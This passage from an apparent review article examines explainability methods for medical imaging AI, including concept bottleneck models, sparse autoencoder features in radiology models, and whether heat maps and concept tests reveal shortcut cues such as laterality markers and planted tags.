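Nearly all of CLEAR's advantage on VinDr-CXR comes from a single label, "no finding", for which CLEAR had an AUROC of 0.693 and CheXzero 0.139. An AUROC that far below 0.5 means CheXzero ranked the images almost backwards. The wording may be the cause, since the standard template turns the opposite of "no finding" into "no no finding". Without this label, the averages are 0.786 and 0.780. The advantage on PadChest is broader, with CLEAR ahead on 35 of the 55 findings.

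The models differ much more on individual findings than on average. On VinDr-CXR, CLEAR was better at recognising nodules and masses (0.793 against 0.662) and pneumonia (0.937 against 0.889). It was worse at recognising an enlarged heart on all three test sets, by a wide margin on VinDr-CXR (0.782 against 0.936). Heart size is one of the easiest things to judge on a chest X-ray, so having a very long list of phrases does not guarantee that a model scores the basic ones well.

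The researchers also trained linear layers on labels from MIMIC-CXR and tested them on 500 CheXpert images. CLEAR did better than CheXzero on pneumothorax (0.894 against 0.679) and pneumonia (0.839 against 0.752), and slightly worse on an enlarged heart and on fluid in the lungs. When a journal reviewer asked whether any patients appeared in both the training and test data, Han and colleagues checked and found none. However, the encoders were trained on other X-rays taken at Stanford, so this test set, unlike the other three, does not represent an unfamiliar hospital.

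### Atelectasis in the cardiomediastinum score

For enlarged cardiomediastinum, training on labels made predictions worse. CheXzero's AUROC on the CheXpert images fell from 0.896 without labels to 0.728 with a linear layer trained on MIMIC-CXR. CLEAR's also fell, to 0.727.

CLEAR's phrase weights suggested why, since most of the highest-ranked phrases for this label described atelectasis and only two described the mediastinum. Han and colleagues then compared MIMIC-CXR images with and without the label, and found that phrases about atelectasis and effusion separated the two groups best. Atelectasis often occurred with the label in the training data, so the linear layer had learned to use atelectasis as evidence for the label.

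To correct this, the researchers kept only the 49,167 phrases about the mediastinum and retrained the linear layer, leaving the encoders unchanged. The AUROC rose from 0.727 to 0.784, still far below the 0.896 that CheXzero reached without labels.

Han and colleagues also report that the corrected predictions depend entirely on mediastinal phrases such as "thoracic aorta enlarged in both ascending and descending portions". This is guaranteed because they had removed all the other phrases. Atelectasis could still influence the scores of the phrases that remain. The higher AUROC is better evidence that the correction was useful.

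### The reviewers' objections

The journal published the reviewers' reports and the replies. The reviewers mainly objected that CLEAR uses the same training approach as CheXzero and that its explanations were "conceptual rather than actionable". Han and colleagues responded by adding the cardiomediastinum correction during the revision. They argue that such a correction is impossible in a model like CheXzero, which offers no way to find the cause of the error.

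This claim goes too far, because CheXzero also compares images with text. Researchers could use its encoders to score the same 368,294 phrases and look for the same pattern. CLEAR's contribution is that it scored the phrases and based its prediction on them. After the revision, the reviewer still considered the method close to earlier work but accepted that the evidence had improved.

Ministral-8B might also invent observations or drop a "no" when it splits up reports. Han and colleagues ran it twice on 500 reports and got identical results for 491. They also asked three radiologists to compare 50 observations with the original reports. On average, the radiologists rated 97.3 percent as faithful and none as invented. Fifteen of the observations contained a negation, and no radiologist found any of them reversed.

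The sample of 15 is small. Even if the language model reversed one negation in ten, a sample of that size would contain no reversals about a fifth of the time. Still, the result suggests that splitting reports this way avoids the crudest mistakes of rule-based labelling.

Han and colleagues also tested how much the results depend on wording, using six ways of expressing presence and absence, such as "no atelectasis" and "negative for atelectasis". Across these wordings, CLEAR's average AUROC on VinDr-CXR ranged from 0.760 to 0.788 with SFR-Embedding-Mistral as the embedding model, and from 0.636 to 0.758 with a model from OpenAI. The choice of embedding model therefore matters more than the choice among these phrases, at least on average.

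These tests changed only the name of the label the user looks for. The concept scores come from CLEAR's own text encoder, a much smaller network, and the tests did not measure whether that encoder gives "no pleural effusion" a low score when the X-ray shows an effusion.

The reviewer who raised the comparison with CheXzero also disputed the claim that every prediction was "traceable to specific radiological observations", because similarity between an image and a phrase is only a statistical association. Han and colleagues agreed. They now write that a prediction can be broken down into weighted contributions from observations, but that the model does not verify whether an observation corresponds to a finding at some place in the image.

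### A high score without the finding

Contrastive training teaches the image encoder to use anything in an X-ray that helps match it to its report. Suppose most reports that mention a pneumothorax belong to patients with a chest tube. The encoder can then match these X-rays to their reports by the tube, and the phrase "small apical pneumothorax" will get a high score for a patient whose lung has fully re-expanded but who still has the tube.

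The phrases that CLEAR selects show that its scores reflect more than visible findings. Han and colleagues also built a bottleneck model from a much shorter list, and their supplement names 47 of its concepts. About 30 describe a change over time, such as "bilateral pleural effusion has worsened" or "left apical pneumothorax resolved". A single X-ray cannot show that an effusion has worsened. The model may have learned what tends to appear in X-rays of patients with such reports, such as signs of severe illness, tubes and monitor leads. "Resolved" is even harder to explain as a visible finding, because the pneumothorax is gone.

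Han and colleagues tested for artefacts by showing three radiologists the ten highest-ranked phrases for each of 13 labels. They judged 89.8 percent of the phrases relevant to the diagnosis and the rest valid but unspecific, and classified none as an artefact. For enlarged cardiomediastinum, the radiologists judged 80 percent of the phrases unspecific, which agrees with the audit.

This test measures whether a phrase fits a label, but a phrase can fit perfectly even if its score comes from the wrong part of the image. The vocabulary also makes artefacts hard to find. Radiologists rarely write about a hospital's marker in the corner of the film, so few phrases could describe it. If the model relied on the marker, the audit would instead show ordinary medical phrases that happen to be associated with the marker.

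CLEAR's image encoder describes each X-ray with 768 numbers, and every concept score is a weighted sum of those numbers. The hundreds of thousands of scores therefore contain no more information than the 768 numbers, and many different sets of phrase weights lead to the same predictions. For example, suppose the score for phrase C always equals the sum of the scores for A and B. A model that gives A and B each a weight of 1 and ignores C makes the same predictions as one that uses only C with a weight of 1, but the two explanations have no phrase in common. The embeddings determine which of the possible explanations CLEAR gives.

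Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026), in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, explain why accuracy cannot show whether the concepts are right. They consider "concepts" that are just random weighted sums of a network's activations. If the activations vary linearly in only m independent ways, m or more of these sums are enough to reconstruct them exactly. The final layer can then reproduce the original network's predictions, although the concepts mean nothing. They confirmed on photographs that random concepts can reach competitive accuracy.

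Under one definition, a set of concept scores is faithful if it comes as close as possible to the true concepts in the images. Random mistakes in the labels from an image-text model may do little damage, because they can cancel out over many images, but consistent mistakes do not. If the image-text model always labels sky as clouds, a bottleneck trained on its labels will learn the same mistake. Similarly, if it always labeled a chest tube as pneumothorax, the bottleneck would learn to do so too.

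Checking which part of the image produced a score would catch some of these errors. *A multimodal vision–language model for generalizable annotation-free pathology localization* describes AFLoc, a model trained on 220,000 pairs of chest X-rays and reports. Its developers tested it on both locating and naming 34 types of chest pathology, and it did better than earlier methods that also learned without images with the pathology marked. If the location is right, the score did not come from a tube elsewhere in the chest, but it could still have come from another cue in the same place.

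### Adding regions and guidelines

ConceptCLIP includes location in the training itself. Nie, He and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *An Explainable Biomedical Foundation Model via Large-Scale Concept-Enhanced Vision-Language Pre-training*, and *Nature Biomedical Engineering* published the final version in 2026. The researchers collected 23 million captioned medical images of many kinds from scientific articles. Software searched the captions for terms from a standard medical vocabulary, which treats synonyms as one concept.

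The model learns to match whole images to whole captions, as CLEAR does. It also divides each image into patches and, for every concept in the caption, finds the best-matching patch and strengthens that match, so no one has to outline the findings. However, the best match may be wrong, and training then reinforces the error. SmartX Lab acknowledges in its 2026 summary of the published paper that the model may sometimes focus on artefacts or noise for this reason.

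Nie and colleagues tested zero-shot concept recognition on images of skin, tissue samples, breast ultrasound and chest CT. ConceptCLIP did about 10 percent better, in relative terms, than two earlier medical models. Including the patches improved the results on all five datasets. A bottleneck model built on ConceptCLIP also had an AUROC 6.13 percentage points higher than the best one built on another image-text model.

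For chest X-rays, the researchers compared groups of images instead of checking individual ones. Cavities and consolidation scored higher in images with tuberculosis, and clear lung fields scored higher in normal ones. This is medically plausible, but a model could produce the same pattern by recognising tuberculosis as a whole and raising the score of every phrase associated with it. The top concepts for pneumonia also depended on the data. Effusion was among the top four with one collection, but opacities replaced it when the researchers added images from other hospitals.

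Harmanani, Long and colleagues added written guidelines in *Vision-Language Models Encode Clinical Guidelines for Concept-Based Medical Reasoning* (March 2026). For each breast image in the training set, a language model wrote a short report from the image, the concepts experts had marked, the diagnosis and the relevant guideline. An image-text model, MedCBR, learned to match images to these reports while also predicting the concepts and the diagnosis.

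MedCBR reached an AUROC of 0.942 on ultrasound and 0.840 on mammograms, compared with 0.848 and 0.796 for an ordinary bottleneck model and 0.600 and 0.700 for the label-free method. But MedCBR predicts the diagnosis directly from the image features, so it is not a bottleneck model. A version that used the same guideline reports but had to predict the diagnosis through the concepts scored 0.920 and 0.831, keeping most of the improvement over the ordinary bottleneck model.

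In the last step, another language model writes an explanation from the predicted diagnosis, the concept scores and the guideline. It has no access to how MedCBR reached the diagnosis, so it may justify a malignant rating by citing irregular margins that did not affect the rating.

The same study shows that fluent explanations can be misleading. A radiologist rated explanations for 20 cases on how well they interpreted and combined the concepts. MedGemma, which received the image and the guideline, got full marks for both, yet it detected only 35 percent of the cancers on ultrasound and 45 percent on mammograms. Harmanani and colleagues suspect that such models name whichever concepts make the simplest explanation, even when the image does not support them.

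### Subtle tumour concepts

The strongest evidence against zero-shot concepts comes from tumour imaging. In *Less Annotation, More Interpretation*, Ma and Gilhuijs (2026) tested whether two specialised image-text models could identify the features that radiologists use to judge a single lesion, such as the shape and margin of a breast mass or the spikes around a lung nodule. The models were Mammo-CLIP, trained on mammograms and their reports, and CT-CLIP, trained on chest CT scans and their reports. The AUROC averaged about 0.50 across the concepts, no better than guessing.

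A model trained on reports of whole scans may learn a lot about the organ but little about the edge of a nodule. CLEAR has similar difficulty with small findings on X-rays. Its AUROC for nodules was 0.665 on PadChest and 0.586 on the Indiana data, compared with 0.966 and 0.935 for pleural effusion.

Ma and Gilhuijs therefore returned to expert labels but tried to manage with fewer. Their model is an ordinary concept bottleneck with two uses of a prior, meaning how often each concept occurs in benign and in malignant lesions. One use sets the starting weight of each concept in the final layer:

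starting weight = logit P(malignant | concept present) − logit P(malignant | concept absent)

The logit of a probability p is log(p / (1 − p)). If 80 percent of masses with spikes are malignant and 40 percent of masses without spikes are, the logits are 1.39 and −0.41, so the weight for spikes starts at 1.79. The prior also guides training on patients without concept labels. If 60 percent of malignant masses have spikes, the model's average spike score for unlabelled malignant masses should be close to 0.6.

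With concept labels for only 10 percent of patients, the average concept AUROC rose from 0.619 to 0.741 for breast masses, from 0.650 to 0.787 for breast calcifications and from 0.597 to 0.642 for lung nodules. The diagnoses were about as accurate as those of a network without concepts. When the researchers removed one component at a time, the starting weights mattered most.

Part of the improvement may be less useful than it looks. The average for malignant masses does not identify which ones have spikes, so the model could give them all a score of 0.6 and all benign masses a lower score. These scores would distinguish masses with spikes better than chance, because spikes are more common in malignant masses, but they would only repeat the diagnosis. Comparing scores within the malignant group would show how much the model had learned about the spikes themselves.

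Replacing wrong concept values with the true ones raised the AUROC for lung cancer from 0.764 to 0.903, so much of the nodule model's error comes from predicting concepts incorrectly. The gain for breast masses was only 0.011. The best priors came from the concept labels of the training patients, which limits the saving in labels. A hospital without such records would need to borrow frequencies from elsewhere or use a radiologist's estimates, which worked slightly less well for the breast lesions.

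## Finding concepts inside radiology models without a list

Concept vectors, bottleneck models and CLEAR start from concepts that somebody has named or written about, so they can miss a cue such as a hospital's marker. A sparse autoencoder first finds patterns that recur in a network's activations, and people or language models then try to name them.

Such patterns are hard to find in single units because many units respond to several unrelated things. *An X-Ray Is Worth 15 Features* (Abdulaal, Fry and colleagues, 2024) gives the usual explanation, which is still a hypothesis. A network can represent far more concepts than it has units by storing each one as a direction across many units. These directions have to overlap, but that does little harm as long as any one image contains only a few of the concepts.

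### Rebuilding activations from a few features

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that researchers train on the activations of a larger one, which they leave unchanged. It learns a long list of features, each with its own direction in the activations, and processes each image in two steps:

1. The encoder computes a strength for every feature by multiplying the activations by learned weights and adding up the products and a constant. Negative totals become zero, which makes the feature inactive.
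2. The decoder multiplies each active feature's direction by its strength and adds up the results, to get as close as possible to the original activations.

Suppose a layer has three activations and the autoencoder has four features. For one X-ray, the activations are (1.2, 2.3, 0.8). The encoder gives feature A a strength of 2 and feature B a strength of 1, and the other two get zero. If A's direction is (0.6, 0.8, 0) and B's is (0, 0.6, 0.8), the decoder computes

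2 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) + 1 × (0, 0.6, 0.8) = (1.2, 2.2, 0.8)

Only the second number is wrong, by 0.1. The training loss combines this error with a penalty for using features:

loss = squared reconstruction error + λ × sum of the strengths

With λ = 0.1, the loss is 0.01 + 0.1 × 3 = 0.31. Without the penalty, the autoencoder could spread every image over hundreds of features, and no single feature would need to match a concept. The penalty also makes active features weaker than an accurate reconstruction requires. Some designs therefore drop the penalty and keep only a fixed number of the strongest features.

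Researchers can also change a feature and measure the effect on the network's output. *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models* (Stevens, Chao and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure for everyday photographs. In the example above, switching off B changes the decoder's output to (1.2, 1.6, 0). Adding back the original error of 0.1 gives (1.2, 1.7, 0), which the rest of the larger network then processes. Because the error is the same before and after, any change in the network's output comes from B.

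### From a number to a name

The autoencoder identifies each feature only by number. Researchers can name a feature by looking at the images that activate it most, as Wu and colleagues did for single units. This takes too long for thousands of features, so they have a language model name the features from those images or their reports.

The images used to name a feature can mislead. Stevens and colleagues found a feature that responded to several pictures of Brazil, but the photographs in a large collection that activated it most were of lamps. A common check is to give a grader the proposed name and a new set of examples, only some of which activate the feature, and ask it to pick out the ones that do. If the name is right, the grader should do much better than chance.

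### Writing reports from features

Abdulaal and colleagues built SAE-Rad, a system that writes chest X-ray reports from named features. An autoencoder, trained on 239,931 frontal X-rays from MIMIC-CXR, expresses 768 activations from a radiology image network using 49,152 features. The language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote a description of each feature, based on the reports of the X-rays that activated it most. For a new X-ray, a language model combines the descriptions of the active features into a report.

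The researchers compared SAE-Rad with two models trained to write reports, CheXagent and Microsoft's MAIRA-2, and with copying the report of the most similar training image. The first score below is the F1 averaged over CheXpert's 14 labels. The second is RadFact, which uses a language model to check whether the sentences of the generated report and the radiologist's report support each other. Both scores run from 0 to 100.

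| System | Labels (F1) | RadFact |
|---|---|---|
| Copied report | 25.5 | 30.0 |
| CheXagent | 22.5 | 36.9 |
| SAE-Rad | 34.3 | 37.2 |
| MAIRA-2 | 41.6 | 50.4 |

SAE-Rad beat CheXagent by a large margin on the labels, but this is less impressive because copying a report also beat CheXagent. SAE-Rad and CheXagent scored almost the same on RadFact. A radiologist who reviewed 165 sentences from 30 reports made 7 percent fewer edits to SAE-Rad's reports than to those of the other systems and found significant errors about half as often. However, the 30 reports came from three systems, so few came from each.

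A better test of the names used a second network that generates an X-ray from a set of activations. Strengthening the "pacemaker" feature added a pacemaker to the image, and weakening it removed the pacemaker. Adjusting the feature for an enlarged heart worked the same way. These results support the names of two features out of tens of thousands.

Abdulaal and colleagues call the system "verifiably faithful" to the image network. That is fair for the feature strengths, which come directly from the network's activations, but not for the text descriptions. These come from reports, so, like CLEAR's phrase scores, they can reflect whatever usually accompanies a finding rather than the finding itself. SAE-Rad also describes only what an image network represents, not why a classifier gave a particular score.

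### Inside a model that writes reports

In *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders* (July 2025), Bouzid, Bannur and colleagues looked for features inside MAIRA-2, a model that can take earlier X-rays and reports as well as the current image. They recorded activations from its middle layer on 158,555 MIMIC-CXR examples and used them to train an autoencoder with 16,384 features, of which about 256 are active at a time.

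GPT-4o proposed a name for nearly every feature based on 50 examples, half of which strongly activated the feature. The researchers gave GPT-4o only the text of these examples because they doubted it could read X-rays reliably. A language model then used each name to predict which of up to 200 new examples would activate the feature, and the researchers scored these predictions by F1.

Only 288 features (1.8 percent) scored above 0.75, and 7,500 (46 percent) scored below 0.5, the level expected from random guessing. Even 0.75 is a modest standard, because with equal numbers of active and inactive examples, a name so broad that the grader applied it to every example would score 0.67. The names tended to be too broad. For example, GPT-4o gave 17 features the same low-scoring name, "Comparative analysis of current and prior imaging findings."

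The best names were much more specific. A feature for the placement or removal of chest tubes scored 0.96, and one for a twisted or calcified aorta scored 0.89. A third, which scored 0.93, responded to the word "however" in the findings, a real pattern in radiology reports but one that doesn't describe the patient's lungs.

The researchers then tried to steer the reports by adding a feature's direction, multiplied by 10, to the activations at every step of generation. Steering with a feature that stands for pleural effusion should make the report mention an effusion and leave the rest unchanged. A language model compared the reports with and without steering for 7,906 X-ray studies and a selection of well-named features.

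Steering seldom worked as intended. For the most successful feature, 11.3 percent of reports changed only in the intended way. Across all features, about 35 percent of reports didn't change noticeably, and unintended changes were more common than intended ones. For some features, more than half the reports changed in unintended ways, with almost no intended effect.

In one successful case, a feature for describing findings without referring to earlier images removed every comparison from the report. The effusion feature added a small effusion to another report, but also replaced a possible infection with probable atelectasis. A feature named for notifying doctors by telephone added a pneumothorax and a second effusion, but did not add any mention of a telephone call.

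Some of the failures may be harmless, since steering can add little to a report that already mentions effusions. Bouzid and colleagues also suggest that the features may mix several concepts or that their steering method is too crude. The naming method may be another cause, because it identifies the inputs that activate a feature, and a feature that detects mentions of an effusion doesn't necessarily make the model write about one.

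### Choosing features by their effect

A later study, *Universal Boosts, Specific Suppressors* (Nooralahzadeh, Gundersen and colleagues, 2026), selected features by their effect on the reports, without naming them. The researchers switched off one feature at a time in three chest X-ray models and counted the errors in the new reports. For the test reports, they switched off the features that had caused errors and doubled the strength of those that had prevented them.

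The main measure, GREEN, uses a language model to compare each report with the radiologist's. It rose for all three models, for example from 27.7 to 28.8 percent for RadVLM. But across 3,314 test cases, RadVLM missed 654 fewer findings and reported 1,112 more false ones, and its total number of significant errors rose by 635.

GREEN divides the number of correct findings by the sum of correct findings and errors, so the score can rise even when errors increase. A report with three correct findings and seven errors scores 3/10, or 30 percent. If it gains one finding it had missed and adds two false ones, it has eight errors but scores 4/12, or 33 percent. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues describe the result as more complete reporting with some repeated stock phrases. A doctor who has to rule out the extra false findings may not see it as an improvement. On X-rays from Indiana, however, the same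 changes reduced total errors by 713.

The study also suggests why steering has side effects. In one layer, switching off any one of 80 features, out of 500 tested, reduced false findings but increased missed ones. These features affect how readily the model reports abnormalities, which a name like "effusion" would not describe.

### Chest X-rays in MedSAE and CXR-LanIC

Two studies from October 2025 looked for features in models that score chest X-rays. *MedSAE* (Renzulli, Lepoutre and colleagues, 2025) applied an autoencoder to MedCLIP, an image-text model, using CheXpert images. The autoencoder turned the 512 numbers MedCLIP produces for each image into 8,192 features, about 30 percent of which were never active. The researchers had MedGemma name each feature from 30 images, then tested whether it could separate 30 images that activated the feature from 30 that did not.

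MedGemma reached at least 70 percent accuracy for 21 differently named features, but for only two of MedCLIP's original numbers. But if Renzulli and colleagues tested every active feature, 21 of about 5,700 is nearly the same share as two of 512. With 60 images per test, guessing would reach 70 percent for about eight of the 5,700 features. However, the researchers removed duplicate names from their count, and they report that high accuracies were more common among the features overall. Accuracy fell when they shuffled the names, so the names do carry some information.

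Many of the best names combine several findings, such as "Pulmonary edema with cardiomegaly". If the feature responds only to the edema, the name is too broad. If it responds only when both are present, the autoencoder has not separated two concepts that a radiologist would want to check individually.

In *CXR-LanIC*, Tang, Zhong and colleagues (2025) started from a classifier trained on MIMIC-CXR X-rays to detect five findings, including an enlarged heart and consolidation. They used transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but predict one set of activations from another. A hundred transcoders produced 1.5 million candidate features, and the researchers kept about 5,000 whose most strongly activating examples looked consistent. A weighted sum of these features then predicted each finding.

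The features do not yet have names, but Tang and colleagues plan to have a language model name them and radiologists review the explanations. A more basic problem is that the transcoders receive the radiologist's report as well as the X-ray. The labels for the five findings came from the same reports, so a feature could predict "consolidation" by detecting the word. The 88 percent accuracy they report is for the original classifier, so it doesn't measure how well the features predict the findings from an image alone.

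### CT and MRI slices, and a network that learned nothing

In March 2026, Wesp, Holland and colleagues at Stanford tested whether an autoencoder that reconstructs its input well has also learned meaningful features (*Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*). They used 909,873 two-dimensional slices from CT and MRI scans of normal anatomy to train autoencoders on two image networks, the biomedical BiomedParse and the general-purpose DINOv3, and on a copy of BiomedParse with random weights.

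The best autoencoder for BiomedParse reproduced about 94 percent of the variation in the model's activations (R² = 0.941). But R² also reached 0.915 for the random network, which had learned nothing about anatomy. On anatomical classification tasks, features from the random network had an AUROC of at most 0.651, compared with 0.907 for BiomedParse's full activations. An autoencoder can therefore reproduce activations accurately even when they contain little medically useful information.

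With only ten features, BiomedParse kept up to 87.8 percent of its AUROC of 0.907 on these tasks, or about 0.80. Guessing would score 0.5, which is 55 percent of 0.907. Measured from 0.5 upwards, the ten features kept about 73 percent of the network's advantage over guessing, which is still a lot for so few features. The tasks concerned anatomy, so the result may not apply to subtle signs of disease.

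*Mammo-SAE* (Nakka, 2025) also found that about ten features could nearly restore a model's accuracy on mammograms. Some of the most active ones responded to the background instead of the mass or calcification, so a small set of influential features isn't necessarily a set of clinical concepts.

### Models that grade models

Language models often grade automatically generated names, and the grader may be the same model that wrote them. In the Stanford study, MedGemma named the 100 most coherent features of each network, and a separate run of MedGemma then tried to pick each feature's name from five options. It chose correctly for 83 of DINOv3's features and 70 of BiomedParse's, against 20 expected by chance. The wrong options were names of other features, so a rough name such as "abdominal CT" could be enough if the other four names referred to other parts of the body. If MedGemma consistently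 mistakes one structure for another, it can make the same mistake when naming a feature and when grading the name.

Haque, Sultan and colleagues (2026), in *MedConcept*, named features using abdominal CT scans and checked the names against radiologists' reports. They gave each feature the closest term in a medical vocabulary, even if no term fitted well. For each scan, MedGemma judged whether the report supported the names of the 25 most active features. The report typically supported 30 to 35 percent of them in one collection and less than 10 percent in another. Some unsupported names may be correct, because reports leave out many normal and minor findings, but a doctor still has little reason to trust a name without looking at the scan.

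People can sometimes name a feature by looking at the scans, even when the reports don't describe it. *Glyph* (Holland, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) used features from abdominal CT scans, reports and laboratory tests to look for early signs of disease. Nearly half of the image features linked to a later illness did not appear consistently in radiologists' reports. One of these predicted sepsis and bacterial pneumonia, and when the researchers looked at the scans, they saw severely swollen, fluid-filled loops of bowel.

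### Different features from the same data

Sparse autoencoders trained from different random weights can learn different features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders with about 131,000 features on one layer of a language model. Runs that differed only in their random starting weights shared 30 percent of their features. Paulo and Belrose conclude that the features are a useful way to divide up the activations, but not a complete list of what the model uses.

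Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, make this instability less worrying. They found that the features that reappear from run to run carry most of the information needed to rebuild the activations and make predictions. The unstable features often cover the same small region of the activations but divide it differently each time. On X-rays, one run might divide effusions by size and another by which side of the chest they are on, and both could be accurate. Two hospitals that trained their own autoencoders on the same model could still get different explanations of it.

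Holland and colleagues applied their trained autoencoders unchanged at another site, where 74.3 percent of the links between features and later diseases held up. The features therefore work for other patients, but a second training run might still have produced different ones.

### What the features leave out

The explanation omits whatever the decoder fails to reconstruct. An R² of 0.941 leaves about 6 percent of the variation unexplained, and that remainder is not necessarily noise. A rare finding such as a displaced rib fracture affects few images, so an autoencoder can fail to reconstruct it with almost no increase in average error, even if the larger network uses it.

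An explanation made only of named features also omits the active features that nobody could name, which may be a large share in MAIRA-2. In *Glyph*, the feature linked to the most later diagnoses, 96 of 141, comes from the CT images and has no satisfactory name. It tends to be active in patients who have had their gallbladder removed, but neither that operation nor the liver conditions that Holland and colleagues checked fully explains its links to later disease. They suggest that it may be a sign of illness that doctors have not yet recognised.

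## Whether explanations expose a model that uses the wrong cue

In 2020, several research groups reported neural networks that detected COVID-19 on chest X-rays with high accuracy. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee trained networks the same way and found that shortcuts accounted for most of the networks' performance (*AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, 2020; final version in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2021).

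### COVID-19 detectors that recognised where an image came from

The problem came from the training data. The positive images were 408 X-rays that volunteers had gathered from scientific articles and websites, while the negative images were 112,120 X-rays from one hospital, the NIH Clinical Center. Any systematic difference between the two sources therefore predicted the label. One such difference was the style of the laterality marker, the letter on the film that shows the patient's left or right side.

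DeGrave and colleagues trained DenseNet-121 on this mixture, then tested it on new X-rays from the same sources and on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain. They report that it lost half its predictive performance on the Spanish images. They presumably mean half of the AUROC above 0.5, since halving the AUROC itself would leave the network no better than guessing.

Networks trained on the Spanish images also did badly on outside data, even though their positive and negative cases came from one region. Simpler networks did badly too. Many of the Spanish patients may have had COVID-19 without visible signs on X-ray, so the researchers tried counting an X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had noted such signs, but the networks still did worse on outside data.

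To find out which cues the networks used, DeGrave and colleagues made heat maps with Expected Gradients. This method works like Integrated Gradients but averages over many real X-rays as baselines, so black pixels no longer automatically get a score of zero. Some maps highlighted the lungs, but many highlighted laterality markers, arrows drawn on the film, the edges of the image or the diaphragm.

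The researchers also trained a second kind of network to redraw negative X-rays to look positive, and positive ones to look negative. It made the lungs whiter or darker, as a radiologist would expect, but it also added and removed markers and changed the image borders. The COVID-19 detectors then usually gave the redrawn images the opposite label. This shows that the changes together were enough to flip a prediction, but not which change mattered.

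Editing one feature at a time showed more clearly which cues the model used. When the researchers swapped the markers of a positive and a negative X-ray, the model's log odds of COVID-19 rose by 13.85 for the negative image, which multiplies the odds by about a million, and fell by 5.63 for the positive image. As a control, the researchers swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size, and only four raised the negative image's score more than the marker did. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top of the picture, where they tended to be in the positive images, also raised the score sharply.

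The heat maps helped here, but the researchers were already suspicious because they knew how the data was put together. They also looked at many maps. Janizek told the University of Washington's Allen School (2021) that a system may appear to behave well on a few X-rays, and that "problems only become clear once you look at many images".

### Shortcuts that people can and cannot see

COVID-19 was an extreme case because the source and the label matched perfectly, but weaker versions of the problem are common. *Auditable CT phenotyping through report-derived radiological observations* (Wu, Witschey and colleagues, 2026) reviews several. Zech and others found that networks trained to detect pneumonia could identify the hospital an X-ray came from more than 99.9 percent of the time. Badgeley and others studied a network that detected hip fractures with an AUROC of 0.78. The AUROC fell to 0.52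 when they compared patients with and without fractures who were alike in other respects, including how the hospital had handled them.

*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) describes brain scan classifiers for Alzheimer's disease that exploited patients' sex and race through cues that, unlike a marker, people cannot see in the images. A heat map could highlight the pixels containing these cues without helping the viewer identify them.

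### Models with a planted cue

Nobody knows exactly how much a model relies on real shortcuts, so Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) planted their own shortcuts for *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They asked whether an explanation could alert an engineer who receives a trained knee X-ray model and doesn't know that it relies on a hospital tag.

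They used two sets of radiographs and one of ordinary photographs:

- 12,282 training X-rays of children's hands, which the model sorted into five stages of bone development
- 5,778 training X-rays of knees, graded from 0 to 4 for osteoarthritis
- photographs of ten breeds of dog

The researchers added a cue to the training images of one class, for example every hand X-ray labelled "pre-puberty" or every grade 2 knee. The cue was a tag with the letters "MGH", a pattern of vertical stripes or a blurred background. They measured how much each model relied on the cue. If a model assigns none of 100 untagged hand X-rays to pre-puberty, but assigns 90 of them to that class when the tag is added, its score is 0.90. Models that scored above 0.85 counted as relying on the cue, and models that scored below 0.1 for every cue and class counted as normal.

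This gives the experiment a ground truth that studies of real shortcuts lack. It also makes the task simpler than in practice, where a cue usually predicts the label only some of the time and a model may combine it with real signs of disease.

### Heat maps that highlight an unused tag

Adebayo and colleagues tested four heat-map methods: plain gradients, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation. For a model that relies on the tag, a correct map of a tagged X-ray would highlight only the tag. They compared the real maps with this ideal map using structural similarity, which measures how alike two images look and equals 1 for identical images. They counted scores of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity and 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate.

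They made the same comparison for normal models, which did not use the tag. A map from a normal model should look nothing like the ideal one.

| Method | Hands: model uses tag | Hands: normal model | Knees: model uses tag | Knees: normal model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.48 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.41 |
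| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.63 |

The maps scored well for models that used the tag, but they also highlighted the tag when the model ignored it. With SmoothGrad on knee images, the figures for the two kinds of model were almost the same. With plain gradients on dog images, the normal model's maps matched the tag better than those of the model that used it (0.76 against 0.71). Someone who saw the tag highlighted could therefore wrongly reject a sound model.

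A likely reason is that a tag has sharp edges and high contrast, so many networks respond to it whether or not it affects their prediction. Guided backpropagation had the highest scores in both columns. This fits the earlier finding that its maps resemble an edge detector's.

The blur was much harder to detect. For models that relied on it, the explanations' similarity to the correct map was between 0.13 and 0.31 on the radiographs, depending on the method. The correct map would highlight the whole background, but a viewer might still conclude that the model used something in the background rather than the blur itself.

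The engineer may also have no tagged X-rays. To simulate this, Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps that faulty and normal models produced for ordinary images. High similarity would mean that the faulty model's maps could not reveal the fault. On hand X-rays, similarity was 0.75 for guided backpropagation but only 0.35 to 0.39 for the other three methods, so those three produced different maps for the two models.

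The researchers nevertheless conclude that the maps would not reveal the tag, which is reasonable even though the scores alone don't establish it. The engineer has only one model, so she cannot compare its maps with another model's, and Arun and colleagues found that separately trained networks often produce different maps anyway. Also, if an image has no tag, its map cannot highlight one.

### Testing the hand models for concepts

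Adebayo and colleagues ran the concept test with TCAV, which measures whether moving a network's activations towards a concept raises a class score. Their clinical concepts were the parts of the hand that a radiologist inspects to judge bone age, such as the finger joints, the wrist and the two forearm bones. They also included the planted cues as concepts, and used a statistical test to compare the TCAV scores of faulty and normal models.

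TCAV scores showed that the faulty models relied on the tag or the stripes when researchers tested for those cues directly, but did not expose reliance on the blur even when researchers tested for it. TCAV also gave fewer false alarms than the heat maps, since it did not indicate that normal models used the tag.

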